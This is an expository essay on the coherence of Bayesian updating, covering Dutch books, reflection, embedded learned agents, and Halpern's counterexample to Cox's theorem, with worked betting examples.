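# Coherence of Bayesian updating in learned agents that reason about their own situation

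## What it means to update coherently

Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs that come in degrees. An agent assigns each proposition it considers a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly it believes the proposition, and changes these numbers by a fixed rule when it learns something. Statisticians program the rule into their software, and philosophers study it as a general norm for reasoning. Most of the theory assumes a reasoner who is separate from what it reasons about, like a gambler watching a horse race. An AI system that asks whether its current conversation is a test, or how many copies of it are running, is reasoning about its own situation. Whether the usual arguments for the rule still hold for such a system depends on their assumptions.

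### Credences and conditioning

Take the gambler first. Let E be the proposition that the course will be muddy, and H the proposition that a horse called Mudrunner will win. The gambler spreads credence over the four possibilities like this:

| | Muddy (E) | Dry (not E) |
|---|---|---|
| Mudrunner wins (H) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mudrunner loses (not H) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the cells where it is true, so the gambler has credence 0.5 in E and 0.4 in H. The credence in H given E, written $c(H \mid E)$, is the fraction of the credence in E that also falls under H, which is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

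Conditioning is the rule that an agent who learns only E should replace its credence in H with its earlier credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Here the dry column goes to zero and the muddy column doubles, from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule preserves the 3 to 2 ratio between the two remaining cells because E is true in both and gives no reason to favour either.

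Bayes' rule gets to the same number from the other direction, starting from how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

$$c(H \mid E) = \frac{c(E \mid H)\, c(H)}{c(E)} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.4}{0.5} = 0.6$$

### Coherence is not accuracy

None of this requires the gambler to know anything about horses. Coherence at a time means only that the credences obey the probability rules: none is negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Someone with 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation breaks these rules. At those prices the person will pay 75 for a ticket worth 100 if A is true, and 30 for a ticket worth 100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays, and the person is down 5 either way. Such a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices and together certain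 to lose, is a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue for the probability rules in the 1920s and 1930s. (Cox's theorem is an attempt to reach the same rules without any betting.)

Coherence over time also requires that credences change by conditioning. It does not guarantee that they are accurate or that they converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. For example, after seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, a coherent observer may become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on their starting credences. Under some theorems, two coherent agents who share ever more evidence must be certain that their opinions will merge. But these theorems hold only under conditions on the agents' starting credences, rely on a contested extension of the probability rules to infinite cases, and do not specify how long merging will take.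 Conditioning can never raise a credence of exactly 0, even in a true hypothesis, so convergence results usually require a grain of truth, meaning some positive prior weight on the process that actually generates the data.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of language models' forecasts by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them. This measure does not depend on how the forecast events turned out, so a model could pass the test and still be badly wrong about the world. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a model's answers with what an ideal Bayesian would believe, because the comparison makes limited sense if those answers fit no single probability distribution.

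For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the truth is. The person with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A is again an example. If we measure inaccuracy by summing the squared distances from 1 for a true proposition and from 0 for a false one, this person's inaccuracy is 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275 lower it to 0.15125 and 1.05125. The improvement is tiny, and coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a coherent agent with a bad prior can be far less accurate than this person.

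### The Dutch book for conditioning

Suppose the gambler plans to break the rule. The credence in E is still 0.5 and the credence in H given E is still 0.6, but the gambler intends to change the credence in H to 0.7 on learning that the course is muddy. In 1973, Paul Teller published an argument, which he credited to David Lewis, that such a plan is certain to lose money. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) presents the argument as three bets on tickets that pay 1 unit if H is true and nothing otherwise.

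A bookmaker makes two of the bets before anyone knows the state of the course. In one, the gambler sells a ticket on H for 0.60, and the sale is cancelled if the course is dry. In the other, the gambler wins 0.05 if the course is muddy and loses 0.05 if it is dry, which is a fair bet for someone with credence 0.5 in E. If the course turns out to be muddy, the bookmaker offers a ticket on H, and the gambler, whose credence in H is now 0.7, buys it for 0.70.

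| Gambler's gain or loss | Muddy, H true | Muddy, H false | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells ticket on H at 0.60, off if dry | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Even bet on mud | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Buys ticket on H at 0.70, only if muddy | +0.30 | −0.70 | – |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The gambler sells a ticket at 0.60 and buys it back at 0.70, losing 0.10 if the course is muddy and nothing if it is dry. The even bet on mud spreads that loss over both cases. With credence $d$ in E, credence $n$ in H given E and planned credence $r$, the loss is $d(r-n)$, here $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ per unit stake. If the gambler planned to move to 0.5 instead of 0.7, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet and collect the same amount. The gambler avoids the loss only if $r = n$, which is conditioning.

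The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan for updating before the evidence comes in. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that this strategy doesn't work against a person who finds that their credence has become 0.7 without having fixed a rule in advance. So the argument supports conditioning as the right plan, but showing that an agent must stick to its plan takes a further argument. The restriction matters less for a trained network, because its weights, while they stay fixed, determine how its predictions respond to every possible input. The network therefore has a rule in advance, whether or not anyone can write the rule down.

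David Christensen had a more basic objection. He argued that a Dutch book at a single time exposes beliefs that conflict with one another, while a Dutch book spread over time exposes only a difference between an earlier self and a later one, which is no worse than a difference between two people. Briggs replies that inference and planning depend on the two selves fitting together better than two strangers do. That seems right for any system that has to carry out tomorrow what it works out today, but it is less obvious for a system whose runs have little to do with one another. Another objection is that an agent may dislike betting, or never bet at all. A defender can answer that the lost money only reveals a disagreement between two valuations of the same bet, which would exist even without the bookmaker.

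### What an agent should expect of its own future credences

The probability rules also limit what a conditioning agent can expect to believe later. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of the propositions $E_1, \dots, E_n$, no two of which can be true together and one of which must be. Then

$$c(H) = \sum_i c(H \text{ and } E_i) = \sum_i c(E_i)\, c(H \mid E_i)$$

The first step is the addition rule, and the second is the definition of credence in H given $E_i$. An agent that conditions will have credence $c(H \mid E_i)$ in H after it learns $E_i$, so the right-hand side is the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one is. The martingale property is that this average equals its present credence. The gambler who conditions will end up at 0.6 or at 0.2, each with credence 0.5, and the average is 0.4, the present credence in H. If the gambler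 planned to move to 0.7 instead of 0.6, the average would be 0.45. The excess of 0.05 equals the bookmaker's profit, because both are the credence in mud (0.5) times the size of the planned departure (0.1).

The property requires only that the average change in an agent's credence be zero. *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses it to measure how far language models entrench their prior views, concludes more strongly that the direction of an update should not be predictable from the prior. But an agent with credence 0.9 that is about to see the answer expects its credence to rise nine times in ten. The average change is still zero because the likely rise is 0.1 and the unlikely fall is 0.9. This average is also calculated from the agent's own credences, so an outsider who knows more may be able to predict which way a perfectly coherent agent will move.

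Bas van Fraassen turned the same idea into a principle about deferring to oneself. His reflection principle, proposed in 1984, requires that an agent's present credence in H, on the supposition that its future credence in H will be $r$, should itself be $r$:

$$c_{\text{now}}(H \mid c_{\text{later}}(H) = r) = r$$

Averaging over the possible values of $r$ gives back the martingale property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen also had a looser version, which requires an agent's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to have. One can argue for that version from accuracy alone. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) describes an agent with credence 0.5 whose updating rule will take it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the outcome of an experiment. A present credence of 0.3 would be closer than 0.5 to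 all three of those values, so 0.5 makes no sense by the agent's own standards.

Reflection has a problem because people can foresee getting worse at reasoning. Christensen gives the example of someone about to take a drug that will make them 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires them to be 99 percent confident now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critical examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sound of the sirens would derange him. Van Fraassen defended a generalized principle without using Dutch books.

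Briggs repairs reflection by specifying exactly when it holds. An agent must obey reflection if it is certain that it will condition and that what it conditions on will be true. Otherwise, it should subtract from its later credence the amount by which it expects that credence to overshoot the evidence. Suppose a magician will report how a fair coin landed. He knows the result with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses, so a report of heads warrants a credence of 0.95 in heads. But he is so persuasive that his listener will become certain of whatever he reports. The expected overshoot is 0.05, so the listener's present credence in heads should be 0.95 on the supposition that they will later be certain of heads.

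The same three bets also make a Dutch book against an agent that violates reflection, but Briggs argues that this Dutch book reveals self-doubt, which is milder than incoherence. The agent suspects that it will fail to condition, and the suspicion may be well founded. An AI system that expects someone to retrain it or feed it false text can therefore coherently decline to trust its later credences.

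### Learned agents and the assumptions they can break

A learned agent is a system whose predictions and actions come from training rather than from a prior that a designer wrote down. A language model that answers questions and operates software is the usual example. The agent's situation is the set of facts about itself that affect what it should believe and do: whether it is currently in training, a test or ordinary use, how many copies of it are running, and what it will output next. Its next output is unusual among these facts because a language model reads its own output back as input, so *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over the sequence of answers that the model has generated.

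*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a player who controls a video game from outside the screen with an agent that is part of the environment it acts on. The player can hold every possible game in mind and never has to think about himself. The embedded agent is smaller than its world, may have copies elsewhere in it, and can come to know its own behaviour.

The arguments above apply to the player. They rest on four assumptions: propositions keep their truth value, the agent knows what it might learn, it forgets nothing, and neither its credences nor its actions affect the facts those credences are about.

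Conditioning works for questions whose answer stays fixed while evidence comes in, such as the atomic number of lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a professor who has a noon meeting and is certain at half past eleven that it is not now noon. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so a professor who only conditions will still be certain of this at noon and will miss the meeting. Similarly, "this conversation is a test" can be true for a language model in one conversation and false in the next, though the same weights produce the answers in both.

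To know what it might learn, an agent needs a complete list of mutually exclusive pieces of possible evidence, and it must never mistake one for another. Richard Jeffrey, who invented the Mudrunner example, relaxed part of this requirement. A glance at a dark sky might raise the gambler's credence in mud from 0.5 to 0.8 without making it certain. If the gambler's credence in H stays at 0.6 given mud and 0.2 given a dry course, the new credence in H is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. But to apply Jeffrey's rule, the gambler still has to know which proposition the glance bears on. A trained system may meet prompts unlike anything in its training, and it usually has no account of how they were chosen.

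An agent that forgets violates conditioning because it loses certainties, but an agent whose memory is intact can also violate it if it might have forgotten something. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, and the guardians will replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who takes the mountain road is certain of it on the way. On arrival, the traveller remembers the mountains correctly but knows that the memory would be there either way, so their credence in having taken that road drops to 0.5. (The Sleeping Beauty problem adds repeated awakenings to this kind of amnesia.) A language model commonly begins a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and it can lose access to the early part of a long task because it can only process a limited amount of text.

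The gambler's calculations assume that the gambler's credences do not affect the race, which depends on the mud and the horse. This assumption may not hold for an agent inside its environment, even when the agent is reasoning about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent is certain it will not take an action, its credence in any outcome given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so it cannot use conditioning to predict what the action would bring about. A trained system's forecast can change the event it describes when people act on it, and when the system predicts its own next output, it is predicting something it will itself determine.

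## Cox's theorem and Halpern's twelve-state counterexample

The Dutch book arguments work on an agent that treats its credences as betting prices. Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins, tried to derive the probability rules without bets, from two modest assumptions about reasoning. His theorem impressed many people in AI, and Peter Cheeseman called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". But Joseph Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) describes a set of beliefs about just twelve possible states of the world that satisfies both assumptions and matches no probability distribution.

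### What Cox set out to prove

Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, began with two schools of thought about what a probability is. If a box holds two white balls and one black, both schools say that a blindfolded person has a 2/3 probability of drawing white. For the frequency school, this means about two thirds of a very long series of such draws would be white. For the other school, 2/3 measures how strongly it is reasonable to expect white on this draw. The frequency school can prove the rules of probability by counting draws, but counting doesn't help with questions that have one fixed answer.

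One of Cox's examples comes from number theory. Mathematicians wanted the smallest number of cubes that is enough to add up to any sufficiently large integer, and they knew that it was 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. G. H. Hardy examined calculations for the first 40,000 integers and for 2,000 integers just below a million. Integers that needed eight cubes stopped appearing early, those that needed seven stopped a little later, and those that needed six became rare. Hardy concluded that the answer was almost certainly not 8 or 7 and probably not 6. The answer is a single number, so it has no frequency, but Hardy weighed the evidence much as a gambler would weigh evidence about a coin.

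John Maynard Keynes had treated probability as a logic of partial belief, and Cox largely agreed with him. But Keynes took the rules of probability more or less as axioms. Cox thought they were too complicated to be axioms, and wanted to derive them from assumptions that people would accept by common sense, without thinking about dice or coloured balls.

### The two conditions

Cox starts with a plausibility function, which assigns a real number $\mathrm{Pl}(V \mid U)$ to a proposition V given another proposition U. Halpern treats each proposition as the set of possible states in which it is true, so "V and V′" is the overlap of the two sets, and "not V" is the set of states outside V. At this stage a higher number means only that a proposition is more plausible, and the numbers need not add up to any fixed total.

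The negation condition is that the plausibility of V fixes the plausibility of not-V. In other words, there is some function S such that

$$\mathrm{Pl}(\text{not } V \mid U) = S\big(\mathrm{Pl}(V \mid U)\big)$$

The conjunction condition is that two plausibilities fix the plausibility of "V and V′": that of V, and that of V′ on the supposition that V is true. So there is some function F such that

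$$\mathrm{Pl}(V \text{ and } V' \mid U) = F\big(\mathrm{Pl}(V' \mid V \text{ and } U),\ \mathrm{Pl}(V \mid U)\big)$$

Probabilities satisfy both conditions, with $S(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(x, y) = xy$. Cox doesn't assume these formulas because he wants to prove them.

Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, motivates the conjunction condition with a traveller's tale. Sir John Maundeville wrote that on a clear day one could still see Noah's Ark on top of Mount Ararat. To believe this on his word, we have to think it probable that he was writing from memory and not making it up; that, if he was, his memory was sound; and that, if both are true, he or his informants had really seen the Ark. We judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the plausibility of the whole story depends on these judgements.

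Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, shows that F cannot depend only on the separate plausibilities of V and V′. For a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible. But "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible, so F would have to return two different values for the same inputs. Van Horn eliminates several other candidates and considers Cox's version the simplest that works, but admits that no compelling argument excludes three that add further plausibilities to Cox's two.

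The negation condition is more controversial. Someone who knows nothing about the star Sirius may have no reason to believe there is life around it and no reason to believe there isn't. Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions describes this person with two numbers, one for belief and one for doubt, which can vary independently. Cox's condition rules that out. Using a single real number also makes any two propositions comparable, so either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. Cox didn't think every pair of propositions stands in such a relation. He thought "tomorrow will be warmer than today" had no defined plausibility given "Caesar invaded Britain".

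### What "isomorphic to a probability" means

Cox's conclusion is that a plausibility function satisfying his conditions is isomorphic to a probability. This means that the plausibilities become probabilities if we relabel them in a suitable way. More precisely, there is a one-to-one function $g$ such that the numbers $g(\mathrm{Pl}(V \mid U))$ obey the probability rules, including the multiplication rule:

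$$g\big(\mathrm{Pl}(V \text{ and } U)\big) = g\big(\mathrm{Pl}(V \mid U)\big) \times g\big(\mathrm{Pl}(U)\big)$$

Cox compares this freedom to the choice of how to measure a staircase. The same steepness can be given as an angle or as the height of a step divided by its width.

Odds, the probability of a proposition divided by the probability of its negation, are a familiar example. The gambler who had credence 0.5 in a muddy course and 0.6 in Mudrunner given mud could have stated these as odds of 1 and 1.5. On this scale $S(x) = 1/x$ and $F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y)$, so the odds on "muddy and Mudrunner wins" are $1.5/3.5$, or 3/7. Relabelling with $g(x) = x/(1+x)$ turns 3/7 into 0.3, the gambler's credence in that combination. This F is therefore multiplication after relabelling, and Cox claimed the same of every F that satisfies his conditions.

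### From nested propositions to the probability rules

The proof begins with four propositions, each of which implies the one before it, so that their sets are nested: $U_1 \supseteq U_2 \supseteq U_3 \supseteq U_4$. For example, let $U_1$ be that someone has drawn a card from an ordinary pack, $U_2$ that the card is red, $U_3$ that it is a heart, and $U_4$ that it is the ace of hearts. Write

$$x = \mathrm{Pl}(U_4 \mid U_3), \quad y = \mathrm{Pl}(U_3 \mid U_2), \quad z = \mathrm{Pl}(U_2 \mid U_1)$$

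With the usual probabilities, these are 1/13, 1/2 and 1/2.

We can work out the plausibility of the ace of hearts given only that someone drew a card in two ways. One way is to combine $x$ and $y$ to get the plausibility of the ace given a red card, which is $F(x, y)$, and then bring in $z$. The other is to combine $y$ and $z$ to get the plausibility of a heart given any card, which is $F(y, z)$, and then bring in $x$. Both give $\mathrm{Pl}(U_4 \mid U_1)$, so they must agree:

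$$F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))$$

An operation with this property is associative. Addition and multiplication are associative, and subtraction isn't.

Now suppose that F is associative for all values of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Cox showed that if F also has continuous second derivatives, there is a function $f$ and a constant $C$ such that

$$C f(F(x, y)) = f(x) f(y)$$

So F is multiplication on the scale given by $f$, up to a constant, which we can set to 1 by choosing the scale. Van Horn gets the same result without derivatives, using a theorem of János Aczél that requires F only to be continuous and strictly increasing.

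The idea behind this result is to use associativity to label plausibilities with numbers. We choose a plausibility $a$ between impossibility and certainty and combine it with itself repeatedly. Since grouping makes no difference, combining $n$ copies of $a$ gives a definite value, and combining that value with the value for $m$ copies gives the value for $n + m$ copies. If we label the value for $n$ copies $n$, F becomes addition of labels. By continuity, some value combined with itself gives $a$, and we can label it 1/2. Repeating this step fills in the scale between the whole numbers. Replacing each label $x$ by $2^{-x}$ then turns addition into multiplication.

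This gives the multiplication rule, but we still need the plausibilities of a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. Raising all the rescaled plausibilities to the same power preserves the multiplication rule, since $(ab)^r = a^r b^r$. Van Horn chooses the power that gives 1/2 to a proposition exactly as plausible as its negation. He then works out the plausibility of one proposition in two ways, as Cox did for F.

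Take "the course is muddy and Mudrunner loses". Let $y$ be the plausibility of mud, 0.5, and $x$ the plausibility of mud together with a win, 0.3. Given mud, the plausibility of a win is $x/y = 0.6$, so that of a loss is 0.4, and the answer is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Alternatively, start from the fact that "muddy and Mudrunner wins" is false, which has plausibility 0.7. Given this, the plausibility of a dry course is 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, so that of a muddy course is 2/7, and the answer is $0.7 \times 2/7 = 0.2$. In general,

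$$y\,S(x/y) = S(x)\,S\big(S(y)/S(x)\big)$$

Negating a proposition twice must also give back its original plausibility, so $S(S(x)) = x$. If $S$ is continuous and strictly decreasing, and these equations hold for all values, then the only solution on Van Horn's scale is $S(x) = 1 - x$, and the plausibilities are therefore probabilities.

### The gap between some values and all values

The argument about the pack of cards proves that F is associative for three numbers that occur together as plausibilities in a chain of nested propositions. It does not prove this for three numbers that never occur together in such a chain, but the later steps require F to be associative everywhere.

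With twelve possible states, there are $5^{12}$ ways to choose four nested sets, because each state can lie outside all of them or inside one, two, three or four. The argument therefore proves associativity for at most about 244 million triples $(x, y, z)$, while there are infinitely many triples of numbers between 0 and 1. If these 244 million triples came arbitrarily close to all the others, continuity would extend associativity to the rest. This requirement is the density condition, and a finite set of states can't satisfy it.

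In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had already given an example of Cox's theorem failing in a finite domain, with $S(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(x, y) = \min(x, y)$, the smaller of $x$ and $y$. Under this rule, a chain of reasoning is exactly as plausible as its least plausible step, so Maundeville's three doubtful steps together would be no more doubtful than the worst of them.

The simplest such plausibility function has only three values. A proposition gets 1 if it is certain given U, 0 if it is impossible given U, and 1/2 otherwise. In a race between three horses A, B and C, "A wins", "A or B wins", and "A wins" given "A or B wins" all get 1/2. If some $g$ turned these numbers into probabilities, the multiplication rule would require $g(1/2) \times g(1/2) = g(1/2)$. Then $g(1/2)$ would have to be 0 or 1, but those values are already assigned to impossible and certain propositions.

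Min is associative, so this example doesn't use the gap in the proof. Cox's smoothness assumption excludes $\min(x, y)$ because it has a crease where $x = y$ and therefore no second derivative there. But on a finite domain, a smooth function could pass through the same few points as min. That function couldn't be strictly increasing, since $F(1/2, 1/2)$ and $F(1, 1/2)$ must both equal 1/2 for the three-value function. Van Horn explicitly requires F to be strictly increasing, and he found that Cox's proof relies on strict monotonicity without stating it.

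This left open whether a smooth, strictly increasing F was enough to guarantee Cox's conclusion.

### Halpern's twelve states

Halpern showed that it isn't. He divides twelve states into four groups of three and gives each state a weight.

| States | Weights | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | $10^4$ |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | $10^8$ |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | $10^{18}$ |

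As with the gambler's credences, the probability of A given B is the fraction of B's weight that lies in A, so state 1 given "1 or 2" has probability 3/5. So far the weights define an ordinary probability distribution.

When U contains states 10, 11 and 12, Halpern then moves a tiny weight $\delta \times 10^{18}$ from state 10 to state 11, so their weights become $(3 - \delta) \times 10^{18}$ and $(2 + \delta) \times 10^{18}$. Otherwise, he uses the original weights. The plausibility of state 10 is therefore $(3 - \delta)/19$ given "10, 11 or 12", but still 3/5 given "10 or 11". Ruling out state 12 thus changes the ratio between the plausibilities of states 10 and 11.

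The conjunction condition determines the value of F at certain pairs of numbers. Each row of the following table uses a single state, a pair of states containing it, and the full group of three.

| Nested sets | State given pair | Pair given group | State given group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| {4}, {4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| {7}, {7, 8}, {7, 8, 9} | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
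| {10}, {10, 11}, {10, 11, 12} | 3/5 | 5/19 | $(3-\delta)/19$ |

In each row, F applied to the first two numbers must equal the third. The change only moves weight from one member of the pair {10, 11} to the other, so the pair stays at 5/19.

If F were associative, it would give the same result for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 whichever two we combined first. Combining the last two first gives

$$F\big(3/5,\ F(5/11, 11/19)\big) = F(3/5, 5/19) = \frac{3 - \delta}{19}$$

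Combining the first two first gives

$$F\big(F(3/5, 5/11),\ 11/19\big) = F(3/11, 11/19) = \frac{3}{19}$$

These differ, so no associative F satisfies the conjunction condition for this plausibility function. The argument about nested propositions doesn't rule this out, because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur in one chain. The first two occur together among states 1 to 3, and the last two among states 4 to 6.

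Therefore no relabelling produces probabilities. Suppose some $g$ did. By the multiplication rule, $g(3/19)$ and $g((3-\delta)/19)$ would both equal $g(3/5) \times g(5/11) \times g(11/19)$, so $g$ would give two different plausibilities the same label and would not be one-to-one. In other words, the agent considers state 10, given its group, slightly less plausible than state 7, given its group, even though it reaches both by steps that it considers equally plausible.

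Yet Cox's conditions hold. For any given U, the plausibilities still add up to 1, so $S(x) = 1 - x$ works. Showing that a suitable F exists is harder. First, no two chains can assign different values to F at the same point. The pair 3/5 and 5/19 causes no conflict, because although 5/19 also occurs among states 4 to 6, it belongs there to state 4 alone, which has no smaller part with plausibility 3/5. The large powers of ten keep the groups from interfering, because a set that draws on several groups has nearly all its weight in the heaviest one. Halpern uses this to rule out other conflicts case by case.

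He also makes $\delta$ small enough that the change never reverses a strict ordering between two plausibilities. F is then increasing at the finitely many points where the conjunction condition fixes its value, and he extends it smoothly to the remaining points. The resulting F is infinitely differentiable, symmetric, and strictly increasing wherever both arguments are positive. It also satisfies $F(x, 0) = 0$ and $F(x, 1) = x$. These properties are at least as strong as those that Cox and many later authors stated.

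Adding the addition rule as a further assumption doesn't help. Hans Reichenbach had done this in a proof of a similar theorem in 1949. If the plausibilities of incompatible propositions add, then splitting a proposition into two parts gives

$$F(x, z) + F(y, z) = F(x + y, z)$$

Reichenbach let $y$ shrink towards 0, concluded that F has a constant slope in its first argument, and obtained $F(x, z) = xz$. Halpern's function also satisfies the addition rule. At $z = 5/19$, the values for 3/5 and 2/5 are $(3-\delta)/19$ and $(2+\delta)/19$, which add up to 5/19. But the pair of states 10 and 11 has only two members, so its parts can't be made arbitrarily small, and Reichenbach's limit can't be taken.

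### Betting against the twelve-state agent

Halpern doesn't discuss betting at these plausibilities, but the following calculation uses only his numbers. Suppose an agent treats the plausibility of A given B as its fair price for a ticket that pays 1 unit if A is true, with the bet called off if B is false. A bookmaker offers three bets, all called off unless the true state is 10, 11 or 12.

| Agent's gain or loss | State 10 | State 11 | State 12 |
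|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket on state 10 at $(3-\delta)/19$ | $(3-\delta)/19 - 1$ | $(3-\delta)/19$ | $(3-\delta)/19$ |
| Buys a ticket on state 10 at 3/5, off if state 12 | $2/5$ | $-3/5$ | $0$ |
| Buys three fifths of a ticket on "10 or 11" at 5/19 per ticket | $3/5 - 3/19$ | $3/5 - 3/19$ | $-3/19$ |
| Total | $-\delta/19$ | $-\delta/19$ | $-\delta/19$ |

The two purchases together amount to buying a ticket on state 10 for 3/19. The agent sells the same ticket for $(3 - \delta)/19$, so it loses $\delta/19$ whichever of states 10 to 12 is true. If the true state is one of the other nine, the bets are called off. The bookmaker can complete the Dutch book by adding a small bet on whether the state is among 10 to 12, like the even bet on mud, so that the agent loses in all twelve states.

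The amount agrees with the formula for an agent that plans not to condition. Given "10, 11 or 12", the agent has credence 5/19 in "10 or 11". Conditioning on "10 or 11" would change its credence in state 10 to $(3-\delta)/5$, but that credence becomes 3/5 instead. Multiplying 5/19 by the difference, $\delta/5$, gives $\delta/19$. Unlike the gambler's bets, these can all be made at once, since the agent has all three prices from the start. Christensen's objection to Dutch books that set an earlier self against a later one therefore doesn't apply.

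Changing the prices wouldn't protect the agent, as long as different plausibilities still got different prices. Prices for conditional bets have to obey the multiplication rule to avoid a Dutch book, and no one-to-one relabelling of Halpern's numbers does. On a finite domain, then, an agent can satisfy Cox's two conditions, even with a smooth and strictly increasing F, and still be exploited by a bookmaker. A defender of Cox may reply that the whole point was to avoid bets, but on such a domain his conditions still allow conflicts that the betting argument excludes.

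The conflict is extremely small, though. Halpern gives no figure for $\delta$, but he requires that the change reverse no strict ordering, which limits $\delta$. State 7 has plausibility 3/19 given "7, 8 or 9", and very slightly less given "2, 7, 8 or 9", because state 2 adds a weight of 2 to a total of $19 \times 10^8$. State 10 also starts with probability 3/19 given its group, and its plausibility after the change must still exceed that slightly smaller number. This keeps $\delta$ below about three billionths, so the guaranteed loss is less than two ten-billionths of a unit per ticket. Halpern conjectured that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is close, in some sense, to one that is isomorphic to a probability, but he didn't say how to measure closeness.

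### What the counterexample refutes

The example refutes the claim that Cox's two conditions, together with smoothness and monotonicity, force plausibilities to be probabilities on every finite domain. It also refutes several later versions of the theorem, including some that AI researchers published in the 1980s. It does not refute Aczél's version, which assumes that plausibilities take every value in some interval, because that is impossible in a finite domain. However, Halpern doubted that Aczél's proof was complete either.

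Halpern's example also refutes a theorem of Terrence Fine's. Fine started with an ordering of propositions by how probable they are, without numbers, and claimed that if the ordering satisfies certain axioms, there are numbers that fit it and combine by an associative F. The ordering given by Halpern's plausibilities satisfies those axioms, after a small adjustment to the example or to Fine's restrictions. Any numbers that fit this ordering have the same ties as Halpern's numbers, and his proof that F isn't associative uses only those ties.

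None of this is evidence against using probabilities. Nobody recommends the twelve-state function, and the probability distribution that Halpern altered to make it is coherent. Halpern's own answer to what his result implies about the use of probability is "Not much." He was questioning only Cox's justification, and there are others. His example suggests but doesn't prove that Cox needed more assumptions for infinite domains.

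### Snow's correction

Halpern had also accused Cox of showing that F is associative for some values and then treating it as associative for all of them. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied to a conference version of Halpern's paper that Cox had made the required assumption and so escaped the counterexample. After the journal version appeared, Snow (1999) wrote in *Cox's Theorem*, a message to a mailing list, that the assumption is on page 6 of Cox's 1946 article, in the second column, just after equation (8). He wrote the message because other scholars had criticized a colleague of his for relying on the theorem.

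Equation (8) is the associativity equation, and Cox states in the next sentence that F must satisfy it for arbitrary values of $x$, $y$ and $z$. In a public reply in May 1999, *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern was embarrassed to admit that Snow was right about the 1946 article, though he noted that Cox hadn't made the assumption explicit in a 1978 paper. He maintained that the correction changed neither his technical results nor their interpretation.

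The sentence comes after a derivation that covers only the values that occur, so a reader could take it as an extra assumption or as a conclusion that Cox thought he had proved. *The Cox Theorem: Unknowns and Plausible Value* (2006) still describes the step as a logical mistake, citing Halpern. On Snow's reading, which Halpern accepted, the proof has no such error, but a defender of the theorem must then justify associativity.

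Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, argues that this makes the theorem less persuasive. Any smooth, associative F is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief, so someone who accepts such an F along with the conjunction condition has accepted most of the conclusion. Even then the proof seems incomplete, because the equations for S also have to hold for values that never occur. Halpern finds it hard to see the longer of those equations as a natural requirement, and he points out that almost no one who discusses the theorem mentions it. Anyone who argues that F must be associative everywhere, even for an agent with only twelve states, would have to explain why it matters how F combines 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, three plausibilities that the agent never has to combine.

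## Repairs to Cox's theorem and whether a finite system meets them

Halpern's twelve-state agent can satisfy Cox's two conditions and still be inconsistent about combinations it never makes. Each repair to the theorem gives a reason why the agent should be consistent about those too. Most repairs do this by treating the agent's few questions as part of a larger setting, such as a long series of coin tosses or a family of other domains. Whether a trained network meets the repairs' requirements depends on how many questions it can answer and how finely it can grade its answers.

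### Density and associativity

The logician Jeff Paris published a proof of Cox's theorem in 1994, and in 1999 it was still the only correct and rigorous one Halpern knew of. Paris assumed that plausibilities run from 0 to 1, that S is decreasing, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. He also assumed the density condition, which makes F associative for every triple of values and yields Cox's two equations for S.

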